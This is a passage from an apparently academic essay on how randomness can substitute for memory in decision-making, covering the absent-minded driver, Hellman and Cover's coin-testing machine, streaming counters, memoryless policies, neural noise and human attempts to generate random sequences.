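All of this also assumes that the coin never changes. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, let an adversary choose the chance of heads before each flip, within a range that depends on which hypothesis is true. The adversary can see every past flip and every past state of the machine. Suppose it can pick anything from 98% to 99.5% under one hypothesis and anything from 85% to 92% under the other. It causes the most confusion by staying at 98% or 92%, the two closest values, for which γ is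 about 4.3. A machine with two states is then wrong about 33% of the time, the same as if the coins were fixed at those values. For observations with more than two possible results, the paper's upper and lower bounds on the error can differ, but one extra state is always enough to make up the difference. So a small memory is still useful against an adversary that can read it, provided that the adversary can't predict the machine's next random move.

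### Biased beliefs from a good use of memory

In Hellman and Cover's problem, the agent cares only about the very long run. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies an agent that must eventually choose between two actions whose payoffs depend on the facts. Until then, it receives informative signals one at a time, with a fixed chance after each period that no more will come. It summarises the signals with a finite automaton.

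Wilson analyses the agent's memory as a game of imperfect recall. In each period a new player takes over, who knows the current memory state but not how it was reached, and chooses where to move after the next signal. All the players want the same payoff. The best rule for the whole agent is an equilibrium of this game, so no player could gain by departing from it. In the supplement, Wilson also proves that an extra memory state raises the best payoff if information matters to the decision and if the signals and the chance that they stop meet a certain condition. In those cases, an agent with two duplicate states would be wasting one of them.

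The best rule can make the agent look irrational. Wilson shows that this rule can account for beliefs that persist despite new evidence, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), and polarisation, in which people who see the same evidence move further apart.

Hellman and Cover's machine shows how this can happen. Ann and Bob each have four states in a row. Heads move them up and tails move them down, but a flip that would move them out of an end state does so with a probability of only 0.01. Ann starts in state 2 and Bob in state 3, so they disagree slightly. They then watch the coin land heads, tails, tails, heads.

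- Ann goes up to 3, down to 2 and down to 1. She ignores the last head with a probability of 0.99.
- Bob goes up to 4, and ignores both tails with a probability of about 0.98. The last head leaves him where he is.

If heads and tails are equally strong evidence, Ann and Bob have learned nothing about the coin. But there is a 97% chance that Ann is firmly convinced of one hypothesis and Bob of the other. If five more heads and five more tails follow, each has only five chances to move, at 1% each, so they will probably go on disagreeing. Being more open-minded would not improve either one's long-run results, because the machine's accuracy comes from staying at the ends.

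This is a possibility result about people, so we can't conclude from somebody's stubbornness that they are using their evidence badly. But people also have other reasons to hold on to their opinions, such as pride, and we can't tell from the model how much of their stubbornness comes from a lack of memory.

### Counting customers

Computer scientists have found similar memory savings in programs that read long streams of data. Icard's example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people came in during the year. Many customers come more than once, and the owner can't keep a list of them all.

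A deterministic method needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of possible customers, even for a rough answer. Suppose 500 people come in during the first half of the year, and they could be either group A or group B, which have half their members in common. Suppose also that the owner's memory would end up in the same state after either group, and that group A comes in during the second half. The right answer is 500 if group A also came in during the first half, and 750 if group B did. The owner must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 20% in one of them. To avoid this, the owner needs a different memory state for each group in a collection where any two groups share no more than about half their members. The largest such collection grows exponentially with the number of possible customers, so the number of bits of memory must grow in proportion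 to the number of possible customers.

A randomised method needs far less memory. The owner picks a random formula, called a hash function, that turns every name into a number between 0 and 1. The same name always gives the same number, but the numbers for different names are spread out as if at random. The owner remembers only the smallest number so far, which a returning customer can't change. With d different customers, the smallest number is 1/(d + 1) on average, so a value near 0.001 suggests about a thousand customers.

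A single minimum is unreliable because it typically varies by about as much as its average. With 400 hash functions, the average of the 400 minima is usually within about 5% of the right value. The owner has to store 400 numbers, whether a thousand people came in or a million. Berg and colleagues report that better methods need a number of bits that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error plus the logarithm of the stream's length.

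Icard treats this as another behaviour that no mixture of small deterministic machines can imitate, but that doesn't seem right for the minimum-hash method. The owner makes all the random choices at the start, when picking the hash functions. Once these are built in, the rest is deterministic and takes no more memory than before. The method is therefore a mixed strategy, and the weighted-average argument applies. If the owner has a probability for every possible stream of customers, some fixed choice of hash functions does at least as well on average as a random one.

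Randomising helps when we want a guarantee for every stream. Any fixed choice of hash functions gives a bad answer for some streams, but a random choice will probably avoid a bad answer whatever the stream. The driver at the stop sign had a similar reason to randomise when minimising the largest expected regret. In practice, nobody can work out which hash functions would suit a restaurant best, and choosing at random avoids the need to.

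Counting visits instead of customers shows more clearly how chance can replace memory. Robert Morris's counter starts at c = 0 and adds one to c at each visit with probability 2^(−c). Each visit raises the expected value of 2ᶜ by exactly one, so 2ᶜ − 1 is an estimate of the number of visits. After a million visits c is around 20, which fits into five bits, while an exact count takes 20 bits. The estimate is rough, but averaging several counters improves it. A deterministic machine with five bits has only 32 states, so it starts repeating itself within 32 visits. No mixture of such machines can do what Morris's counter does, because the counter has to make new random choices as the visits go on. Returning to an old guess with a small probability at each head uses the same method.

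### Why chance is thought to save little in standard computing

Most researchers expect chance to make no difference to which problems are feasible, even though it can save so much memory. In the usual notation, they believe that P = BPP for running time and L = RL for programs with logarithmic memory.

The main reason for believing that P = BPP is that a program doesn't need truly random digits if it can't distinguish them from pseudorandom ones. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits that looks random to any program with limited time. Complexity theorists have shown that good enough generators exist if certain problems are as hard as they appear to be. A deterministic program can then run the randomised one with every possible seed and take the most common answer. With 20-bit seeds, that takes about a million runs. The seed length only has to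 grow as the logarithm of the input length, so the number of runs grows as a fixed power of the input length, and the procedure still counts as feasible.

Researchers have found deterministic replacements for well-known randomised methods, which is some evidence that programs don't need randomness to save memory. For example, a program can wander through a maze at random for long enough to find out whether two places are connected, while remembering little more than where it is. In 2005 Omer Reingold published a deterministic method for the same problem, and the memory it needs also grows only as the logarithm of the size of the maze.

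None of this conflicts with Hellman and Cover. A program whose memory grows with the logarithm of its input's length can count its own steps, so it has the clock that their agent lacks. The standard classes also ignore constant factors, so saving four bits, or even half the memory, would not change a problem's class. These programs can also reread their input, which an agent that sees its evidence only once can't do. For example, a restaurant owner with a complete visitors' book could count the different customers exactly, without randomness and with very little memory, by checking whether each name appears earlier in the book.

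## Randomness as a resource: acting without remembering

The agents in the last section needed memory to learn from what they saw. An agent that takes several actions also needs memory to keep track of what it has already done. If it has too little memory, choosing actions at random can sometimes partly make up for the shortage.

### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example comes from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, he should leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

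A deterministic plan must therefore treat both exits alike. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans is worth 0.5, so it doesn't help. But suppose he makes a new random choice at each exit, and leaves with probability p. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice. His expected payoff is

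4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best probability is p = 1/3, which gives him 4/3. He then gets home two ninths of the time, sleeps at the motel four ninths of the time, and takes the wrong exit one third of the time.

Icard models the driver as a machine with one state. A machine with two states could continue in one and exit in the other, so it would get 4 every time. Lacking that bit of memory therefore lowers the driver's payoff by 3 units, and randomizing recovers only a third of a unit.

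Randomizing recovers even less on a longer road. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the story is more realistic if the driver has to find the 17th exit. Suppose this exit is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth nothing. His best strategy is to leave with probability 1/17 at each exit, which gets him home about 2.2% of the time. If he has to find the 100th exit, his chance falls below 0.4%. *Imperfect-Recall Games* defines the degree of absentmindedness as the largest number of times a player can meet the same decision in one play. It is 2 in the original story and 17 when he has to find the 17th exit.

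In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study how much a player would gain from perfect recall, and how that gain depends on the degree of absentmindedness and on the chance events in the game. They find that the gain has no upper limit in general, so randomizing can make success possible for a forgetful agent but still leave it very unlikely.

### Reconsidering on the road

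Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in what happens when the driver reaches an exit. If he plans to leave with probability 1/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. When he finds himself at an exit, he should therefore think it is the first with probability 3/5. If he could now choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he would choose 2/3. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn. The only plan he would not want to change this way is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar.

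Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to leave with probability 1/3 at the other exit. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so his expected payoff is 8/5. If he continues, he can expect 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, which also gives 8/5 overall. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply that treating behaviour at the other exit as fixed is a plausible assumption but not the only reasonable one.

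The driver randomises on both accounts, which disagree only about the probability he should use. In Aumann and his co-authors' calculation, leaving and continuing are each worth 8/5 at any one exit. The weighted-average argument therefore still holds for that single decision, and tossing a coin is no better than simply leaving or simply continuing. The driver gains from randomising only because he has to follow the same rule at both exits, and the best such rule is random.

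### Thirty-five stop signs

The motorway driver has to do one thing at exactly the right time, but Icard also describes a driver who only needs to do something about the right number of times. She will meet 35 stop signs. Her average loss from skipping a sign is 2, as before, but the wear on her car now compounds, so her total loss from stopping K times is 1.1ᴷ.

If she stops at every sign, the total is about 28.1. The last stop adds about 2.6, which is more than the expected amount added by skipping a sign. Her best plan is to skip any three signs and stop at the other 32, for a total of about 27.1. If she skipped them all, the total would be about 70.

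Suppose she can't remember what she has done, and skips each sign with probability q. Each sign multiplies the wear by 1.1 if she stops and leaves it unchanged if she skips, so her expected cost is

70q + (1.1 − 0.1q)³⁵.

This is lowest, at about 27.4, when q is about 0.08. Icard suggests skipping with probability 0.1, which is almost as good.

We can compare this with what she could do if she had more memory but no coin:

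| Rule | States | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 1 | 28.10 |
| Skip the first sign, then always stop | 2 | 27.55 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.08 | 1 | 27.37 |
| Skip the first two signs, then always stop | 3 | 27.23 |
| Skip the first three signs, then always stop | 4 | 27.11 |

The coin helps her more than one extra state would, but less than two. It gives her about three quarters of the benefit of a perfect memory, compared with a ninth for the motorway driver. She benefits more because she loses little by skipping two or four signs instead of three, so a rough count is almost as good as an exact one.

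The compounding matters too. Without it, she would do best to stop at every sign, as in the earlier examples.

### The mayor's umbrella

In both examples, the agent's actions affect what happens later. Kalai and Solan's *Randomization and Simplification* shows that randomness can help even when actions have no later effect. In its example, a town's weather repeats the pattern rain, rain, sun. Every morning the mayor decides whether to take an umbrella, scoring 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 otherwise. The mayor sees each day's weather but has only two memory states, A and B, and takes an umbrella in A but not in B.

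The day after a sunny day is always rainy, so the mayor should then be in state A. If a deterministic rule keeps the mayor in A after the first rainy day, it must also do so after the second, and the mayor carries an umbrella in the sun. If the rule moves the mayor to B after the first rainy day, the mayor has no umbrella on the second. Either way, the mayor is right on two days out of three.

Now suppose that the mayor moves from A to B with probability p after each rainy day, stays in B if it rains again, and returns to A after a sunny day. The mayor is always right on the first rainy day, right on the second with probability 1 − p, and right on the sunny day with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The average payoff is

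(2 + p − p²)/3,

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 3/4.

The random move acts as a noisy clock. The mayor wants to switch after two rainy days, and a switch with an even chance of happening after each rainy day takes two on average. It happens on time in a quarter of the cycles, a day early in half, and not before the sunny day in the remaining quarter. Either mistake loses one day, which is no worse than always taking an umbrella, so the mayor gains a day in a quarter of the cycles and loses nothing in the others. With a third state, the mayor could count the two rainy days and be right every time.

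Using chance to keep rough track of time often doesn't help, though. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern rain, rain, rain, sun. A mayor who always takes an umbrella is right on three days out of four, and Kalai and Solan report that no two-state machine can do better, even if it randomizes.

We can see the difficulty by trying the same random rule as before. If the mayor switches after the third rainy day, the cycle is perfect, one day better than always taking an umbrella. If the mayor switches after the first rainy day, the next two days go wrong, one day worse than always taking an umbrella. The early switch has probability p. Switching after the third day requires not having switched after the first two, so it has probability p(1 − p)², which is smaller than p when p is above zero. Switching after the second rainy day neither gains nor loses a day, so on average the random rule does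 worse than always taking an umbrella.

Chance does not help with long seasons either. Kalai and Solan imagine a town with 197 rainy days followed by 168 sunny ones. A mayor who takes an umbrella whenever it rained the day before will be wrong only twice a year. Suppose we add a probability p of moving from A (umbrella) to B (no umbrella) after rain, and a probability q of moving from B to A after sun. Kalai and Solan's proof implies at least 2 + 96p + 82q mistakes a year, so any randomness here makes things worse. The mayor doesn't need a clock because he can tell from the weather when to switch. Kalai and Solan calculate that a machine that couldn't see the weather would be right on at most 219 days a year if it had fewer than 365 states.

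In problems like the mayor's, only the moves between states need to be random. Because the mayor's choices do not affect the weather, we can consider each state separately. The best action in a state is to take an umbrella if more than half the days the mayor spends there are rainy, and to leave it at home if fewer than half are. Choosing at random cannot improve on this. Hellman and Cover's machine also randomises only its moves.

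An agent with only one state therefore gains nothing from randomness in such a problem, since it has no other state to move to. The two drivers also have only one state, but they do gain from acting randomly, because an exit ends the journey and each stop makes later stops more expensive.

### Where Kuhn's theorem breaks

Kuhn's method replaces an agent's coin tosses with a single draw among deterministic plans. If we apply it to the three agents above, some of the plans, including the ones that produce the gain, don't fit in the agent's memory.

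| Agent | Behaviour that chance makes possible | How often it happens | States needed without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driver, one state | Continue, then exit | 22% | 2 |
| Stop-sign driver, one state | Skip exactly three signs | 23% | At least 4 |
| Mayor, two states | Umbrella on both rainy days but not on the sunny one | 25% | 3 |

Fresh tosses can produce all of these behaviours, which a draw among the plans that fit never does, but they also produce some worse ones. Whether the agent gains overall depends on the payoffs. In the town with three rainy days in a row, the random rule also makes a perfect cycle possible, but the bad cycles outweigh it.

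Some kinds of forgetting give an agent no reason to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein, crediting Isbell, prove that tossing coins along the way can be strictly better than every deterministic plan only if the agent is absent-minded. An absent-minded agent can face the same decision twice in one play without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

To prove this, suppose that each decision comes up at most once. If we fix the agent's behaviour at every decision but one, its expected payoff is a weighted average of what it would get from each action at that decision. We can therefore replace its random choice there with the best action without lowering the expected payoff. Repeating this for every decision gives a deterministic plan that is at least as good as the random one.

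This fails for an absent-minded agent because the same probability appears in the calculation more than once. That is why the motorway driver's payoff contains p² and the stop-sign driver's cost contains a 35th power. The mayor has the same problem, since being in state A after a rainy day could mean that one or two rainy days have passed.

Conversely, if an agent is absent-minded, we can always choose payoffs that make randomising worthwhile. We reward an outcome that it can reach only by acting differently on two occasions it can't tell apart, and give it nothing otherwise.

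Kuhn's theorem also fails for the player described earlier, who chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. But she always knows whether she is making her first choice or her second. She can plan to go left both times if she wants the choices to match, or left and then right if she wants them to differ, so she never needs a coin. If she also could not tell her first choice from her second, and wanted them to differ, she would always fail without a coin and succeed half the time with one.

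*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* points out that mixed strategies assume some memory, since they coordinate a player's actions across decisions. If the forgetful player draws "left both times" or "right both times" at the start, she has to remember which one she drew. Models of forgetful players therefore usually let them randomise only separately at each decision.

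A clock removes absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have taken place, so they can't mistake a later decision for an earlier one. A driver with such a clock would know that his second decision must be at the second exit. He could forget everything else about the journey and still get home every time without randomising.

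### Acting on an ambiguous signal

Robots and learning programs often can't see everything that matters to their decisions. In a partly observable decision problem, the world has a hidden state, and the agent receives a signal that may be the same in several states. A memoryless policy chooses an action using only the current signal.

If the signal always reveals the state, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes. Otherwise, a random memoryless policy may do much better than any deterministic one, and a policy with memory may do better still. When Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied this problem in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), most theory about learning from rewards assumed that the program had access to the complete state of its environment.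 They proposed including random policies among the candidates.

To see why randomness can help an agent without memory, imagine a robot that moves between two rooms that look identical. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. If the robot picks the correct side, it earns 1 and moves to the other room. Otherwise, it earns nothing and stays where it is.

A memoryless robot that always goes left will get out of one room at most once and then stay stuck forever, so its long-run average is zero. Suppose instead that it goes left with probability q. It leaves the first room with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so in the long run it spends a share 1 − q of its time in the first room and q in the second. Its average payoff is

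(1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/2. With one bit of memory, it could alternate between left and right. It would make at most one mistake, at the very start, and earn 1 at every step after that.

The best probability can differ from one half. In an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), one action always gives a reward of −0.5, while the other gives −1, 0 or 2 depending on a hidden state. The agent receives the same signal in every state. If it must follow the same rule at every step, it does best by taking the first action about 39% of the time.

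The robot in the two rooms should keep tossing its coin even if it knows exactly how the rooms work, so it isn't tossing the coin to explore. It could stop if its rule could change over time, because it could then go left on odd steps and right on even ones. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives examples in which such time-varying policies beat fixed ones. But a robot that follows one needs to know what step it is on, so it is again relying on memory, in the form of a clock.

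The best rule can be hard to find even when an agent has little memory. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Michael Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that one-player games with imperfect recall are NP-hard even if the player is not absent-minded. Some deterministic plan is always optimal in that case, so randomness is not the main source of the difficulty. The designer of a forgetful agent may therefore need a lot of computation to find a rule that the agent can follow with almost no memory. The paper also extends the class of such games that a computer can solve quickly, partly by changing the order of the actions.

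### Games without end

In the cases so far, a few extra memory states would have removed the need for chance, but this is not always true if play continues forever. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, study games in which two players move a token around a graph without end. Computer scientists use these games to design controllers, with one player representing the controller and the other its environment. The players see every move, so Kuhn's theorem would hold if they had unlimited memory. Main and Randour ask what happens if the players can have any finite number of memory states.

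Their machines can use chance to pick the initial state, to pick actions, or to move between states. A machine that uses chance only to pick its initial state has a mixed strategy, and one that uses chance only to pick actions has a behavioural strategy.

A machine with only one state can toss a fair coin in every round to choose between actions a and b. If nothing else in the game is random, no mixed strategy with a finite memory can match this machine, however many states the strategy has. As in Megiddo's example, the mixed strategy would produce some endless sequence of actions with positive probability, whereas the coin tosses produce each such sequence with probability zero.

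A behavioural strategy can imitate any mixed one, but it may need far more memory. The machine that implements it must track which initial states could have led to the play so far and choose each action with the right probabilities. Main and Randour prove that the number of states this machine needs can grow exponentially with the number of initial states in the mixture.

Some behaviours require chance both before the game and during it. Suppose a machine tosses a coin before the game. If it lands heads, the machine plays *b* forever, and if it lands tails, the machine tosses again in every round to choose between *a* and *b*. The machine has a one half chance of never playing *a*, but an observer who has seen only *b* can never rule out *a* in the next round. A machine that uses chance only to pick actions can't behave like this. If *a* is possible in every round, its probability always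 stays above some positive minimum because the machine has finitely many states, so the machine is certain to play *a* eventually.

Random moves between states, together with either random actions or a random initial state, are enough to reproduce every behaviour of these machines. For example, we can replace the one-state coin tosser with a machine that has one state for a and one for b, and is equally likely to be in either each round. Its actions are deterministic, but it needs two states instead of one. This replacement wouldn't help the absent-minded driver, because with a second state he could get home every time without any randomness.

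*How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) compares three definitions of a randomised strategy. In the most general games it considers, a player who wins with probability one under one definition can lose with probability one under a weaker definition. In more ordinary games, translating between the definitions is possible but can require infinite memory, even in simple cases.

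Main and Randour also point to a series of papers that use randomness to simplify strategies or reduce the memory they need. For example, a guard stands in a square with n gates, walks to one gate and back in each round, and must keep returning to every gate forever. A deterministic guard needs n memory states to visit the gates in turn. A guard who picks a gate at random each round needs only one state, and with probability one will visit every gate infinitely often.

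The random guard may leave a gate unvisited for any length of time. Suppose there are two gates, and neither may go unvisited for ten rounds in a row. A guard who alternates between them never fails and needs only two memory states, whereas one who tosses a fair coin each round is certain to fail eventually, after about a thousand rounds on average.

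## Whether randomness is free to the agent

On the default view, acting at random is free, and an agent uses resources to become more predictable. On the resource view, the agent usually does the same thing every time unless it tosses a coin. Icard assumes that it can do this for free, as often as it likes and with any bias it wants. Some psychologists and computer scientists hold a third position, that acting at random takes work.

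We can't tell from the mathematics of the softmax rule whether randomness is free to the agent, because the information processing needed to reach a distribution depends on the agent's default. An agent that starts with even odds between two actions needs 0.64 nats to take one of them 99% of the time. If it instead takes one action 99% of the time by habit, it needs 1.61 nats to get to even odds. Even on the default view, acting at random takes a lot of processing for an agent with firm habits, so we need evidence about how real agents come to do it.

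### Noise in neurons

Some of the best evidence for randomness as a default comes from the brain. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at a particular angle. A neuron's average rate of firing is a fairly reliable guide to the angle, but the exact pattern of its spikes, the brief pulses that it sends to other neurons, is irregular. Icard credits Tolhurst, Movshon and Dean (1983) with first showing that a random process describes these patterns best. If a neuron fires λ times on average in some period, the probability that it fires k times is roughly

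λᵏe^(−λ)/k!,

which is the Poisson distribution. With an average of 10 spikes, the actual number typically varies by about three in either direction. Real neurons differ slightly from this model, partly because they need a short rest after each spike.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) looked for the source of the irregularity. According to Icard, they found that a neuron's spikes follow reliably from the voltage across its membrane, which depends on signals from neighbouring neurons. The neuron therefore seems to add little randomness when it turns voltage into spikes. The noise may enter earlier, perhaps through the behaviour of single molecules. Whether the process is fundamentally random makes little difference to a model of choice, as long as the agent can neither predict it nor easily suppress it.

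But a brain can make reliable choices with noisy neurons by averaging over many of them. Suppose it chooses between left and right by comparing two groups of neurons. Each neuron for the better side fires 12 times on average, and each neuron for the other side fires 10. With one neuron per group, the brain makes the wrong choice about a third of the time. With ten per group, it is wrong 9% of the time, and with a hundred, about once in 100,000 choices.

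This works only if the neurons vary independently. If they all receive signals from the same noisy cell in the eye, they share its errors, and averaging their signals later cannot recover the lost information. With a hundred neurons on each side, even a correlation of 0.1 between neurons in the same group would raise the error to about 10%.

The example fits the default view in one respect, since the agent needs extra neurons to be more precise and can never be completely certain. But the number of neurons does not grow the way relative entropy does. Once the error is small, each tenfold reduction takes roughly 25 more neurons on each side, and there is no limit to how many the brain could use, whereas the relative entropy of moving from even odds to certainty is only 0.69 nats.

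Icard considers it an open question how much of the noise in neurons reaches behaviour, and whether an organism can use it when randomness would help. The default view requires only that the noise reach behaviour, while the resource view also requires that the agent can use it. For example, a driver who wants to skip 8% of stop signs must be able to turn whatever noise she has into roughly that probability.

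### Noise that makes a weak signal detectable

An agent can also benefit from noise that it neither produces nor controls. In stochastic resonance, noise lifts a weak signal over a threshold that the signal could not reach alone.

In Icard's example, a signal is equally likely to be present, with a value of 1, or absent, with a value of 0. A detector responds if its input is above 1.25. Without noise the input is never more than 1, so the detector never responds and carries no information. Suppose the input also includes noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/4. If the signal is present, the detector responds whenever the noise is above 0.25, which happens 31% of the time. If the signal is absent, the noise has to be above 1.25, which happens only 0.6% of the time, so a response is strong evidence that the signal is present.

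| Variance of the noise | Responds when signal is present | Responds when signal is absent | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/16 | 16% | below 0.001% | 0.08 |
| 1/4 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 45% | 27% | 0.03 |

The detector misses most signals if there is too little noise, but if there is too much, it responds almost as often without a signal as with one. Icard's noise variance of 1/4 is close to the best.

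If the agent can set the threshold, adding noise no longer helps. With a threshold of 0.5 and no noise, the detector responds exactly when the signal is present, and its response carries a full bit of information. Adding noise with a variance of 1/4 would reduce this to 0.37 bits.

We could have predicted this from the case against randomising. Mutual information is convex in the agent's way of responding, so a random mixture of ways of responding never carries more information than they carry on average. Here each possible value of the noise gives one way of responding. If the agent could add a fixed amount to the input instead, any amount between 0.25 and 1.25 would make the detector perfect. Noise helps only an agent that can neither add a fixed amount nor move its threshold.

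Whether this counts as a rational use of randomness depends on whether we treat the threshold as a fixed part of the agent. Some researchers have suggested that adjusting a threshold could itself take resources, but Icard points out that this needs a separate argument. Paddlefish provide some evidence of the effect in nature, since they detect plankton better when experimenters add the right amount of electrical noise to the water. But that noise came from outside the fish, and researchers still disagree about whether any organism uses its own neural noise this way.

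### Asking people to be random

If people could randomize without effort, they should be able to produce a random sequence on request. Psychologists have tested this for decades by asking people to call out digits as if drawing them from a hat, or to imagine tossing a coin. Icard cites Wagenaar's 1972 survey of such experiments to support the common belief that people can't do it. This is still the consensus. In *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, Angelike and Musch (2024) report that people generally produce systematic patterns that make their choices predictable. They also mention a complaint that researchers measure randomness in so many ways that studies are hard to compare.

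The mistakes people make when they try to be random are quite regular. If you draw digits from 0 to 9 at random, about one in ten should match the one before, but people strongly avoid such repeats, according to *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*. When they imagine tossing a coin, they switch between heads and tails too often. They also favour some digits over others and slip into counting.

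There is good evidence that generating random numbers takes effort. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* notes that people's responses become less random when they have to do something else at the same time. Researchers use the quality of the digits to measure how much attention the other task takes. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* reports that damage to the frontal lobes also makes performance worse. *A Time Series Approach to Random Number Generation* describes a common explanation: people have to suppress habitual responses while keeping track of what they have said recently.

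Biesaga and Nowak (2024), in *The role of the working memory storage component*, argue that people have no internal source of random series and instead try to imitate a random process. Someone who does this has to remember recent choices to judge whether the sequence still looks random. Avoiding repeated digits, for example, requires remembering the last one. A person with an internal source of randomness would not need to remember anything, so a second task that occupied their memory should not make their choices less random.

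People may also have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. Someone who believes that a random sequence rarely repeats a digit will avoid repeats even with a perfect source of random digits. Their errors would then reflect a false belief rather than an inability to be random. This could explain why people switch too often, but it doesn't as easily explain why a second task would make the errors worse, since people presumably have the same idea of randomness whether they are busy or not.

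How much these errors matter depends on the task. Suppose someone calling heads or tails switches 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each call still has 0.97 bits of entropy, but an opponent who bets on a switch every time wins 60% of the rounds. The driver with 35 stop signs wouldn't be harmed by avoiding two skips in a row, because she wants to skip about three signs, and spacing out the skips would, if anything, bring her total closer to three.

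She may not need a source of randomness in her head. Icard suggests that the second hand of a clock is random enough for some purposes. If she skips a sign whenever the second hand is in the first five seconds of a minute, she skips about 8% of them, which is almost exactly the best rate. She only has to avoid reaching the signs at regular intervals that match the clock.

### Playing for money

Rapoport and Budescu (1992) had people play a competitive game for money, in which a predictable player would lose, instead of asking them to be random. Icard reports that the players' sequences passed fairly strict statistical tests and largely avoided the patterns that had been easy to detect in earlier experiments, such as too few long runs of the same move.

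A few players used simple deterministic strategies and earned at least as much as random play would have. Against an opponent who plays completely at random, every strategy has the same expected payoff, so a deterministic player loses nothing on average. If the opponent's play has a pattern, a player who spots it can do better than random. Other players used non-random strategies and did worse.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can come much closer to randomness than the older studies suggested, but it does not show that they can do so without mental effort. The improvement could have come from the money, which gave them a reason to make an effort, or from the game, which meant they no longer had to think about what a random sequence looks like. A player could also look random without any source of randomness of their own, by basing each move on the opponent's recent moves, which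 were irregular. A useful test would be to give players a second task during the game. If randomness takes no mental effort, their play should stay as random as before.

### When randomising costs more than a fixed move

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when randomising reduces a player's utility. In ordinary game theory, every game with finitely many players and moves has one, provided players can randomise. Halpern and Pass have each player choose a computer program to play the game, and let the player's utility depend on the program's complexity as well as on the result.

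In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. From each player's payoff, 1 is deducted for using a program that always plays the same move, or 2 for using one that randomises. This game has no equilibrium. If a player randomises, then by the weighted-average argument some fixed move does at least as well against whatever the other player is doing, before deductions. The fixed move also has a smaller deduction, so the player should switch. Neither player can therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by changing to the move that beats the other's.

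The argument works however small the extra penalty for randomising is, as long as the three fixed moves carry the same penalty. In the usual equilibrium, each move does equally well against an opponent who randomises evenly, so a player has no positive reason to randomise, and even the slightest extra penalty makes a fixed move better. But the failure is also small when the penalty is small. If randomising carries an extra penalty of 0.01 and both players do it evenly, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching.

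Who does the randomising also matters. Imagine a large population in which a third of the players always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors. If we pair them at random, each faces an opponent who is equally likely to play any move, and nobody can gain by changing moves. No player has to randomise, because the randomness comes from the pairing.

Halpern and Pass give another version in which tossing a coin is free, but a program is penalized for running longer than 10,000 steps. No fixed number of fair tosses can give a probability of exactly one third, because T tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely results and 2ᵀ is not divisible by three. A program can toss twice, play rock after two heads, paper after heads and tails, scissors after tails and heads, and start again after two tails. This makes the three moves equally likely, but there is always some chance that the program runs past 10,000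 steps. Since playing a fixed move is never penalized, there is again no exact equilibrium. The problem is only theoretical here, because a program that gives up after 10,000 tails and plays rock is random for all practical purposes.

Halpern and Pass think the cost of randomising plausibly explains why rock-paper-scissors champions don't play at random. But as they note, champions also have a simpler reason, which is that a player who randomises evenly can't expect to beat anyone. Halpern and Pass also acknowledge that their framework can justify almost any strategy if we make the alternatives costly enough, so it explains little without independent evidence about the costs.

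A randomising program can also need less computation than a deterministic one. Suppose a player has limited time to find out whether a large number is prime. Deterministic polynomial-time methods exist, but programmers use randomised ones because they are much faster. If only a randomised test can finish in time, the player does strictly better by randomising. We therefore can't treat randomness as adding a fixed amount of computation, because its effect depends on what the program does and on what the alternatives are.

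### How many random bits a game needs

We can also ask what happens when an agent runs out of randomness. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study a game in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit if the coins match, and the other wins a unit if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a game with n rounds, each player chooses at random every round and so needs n random bits.

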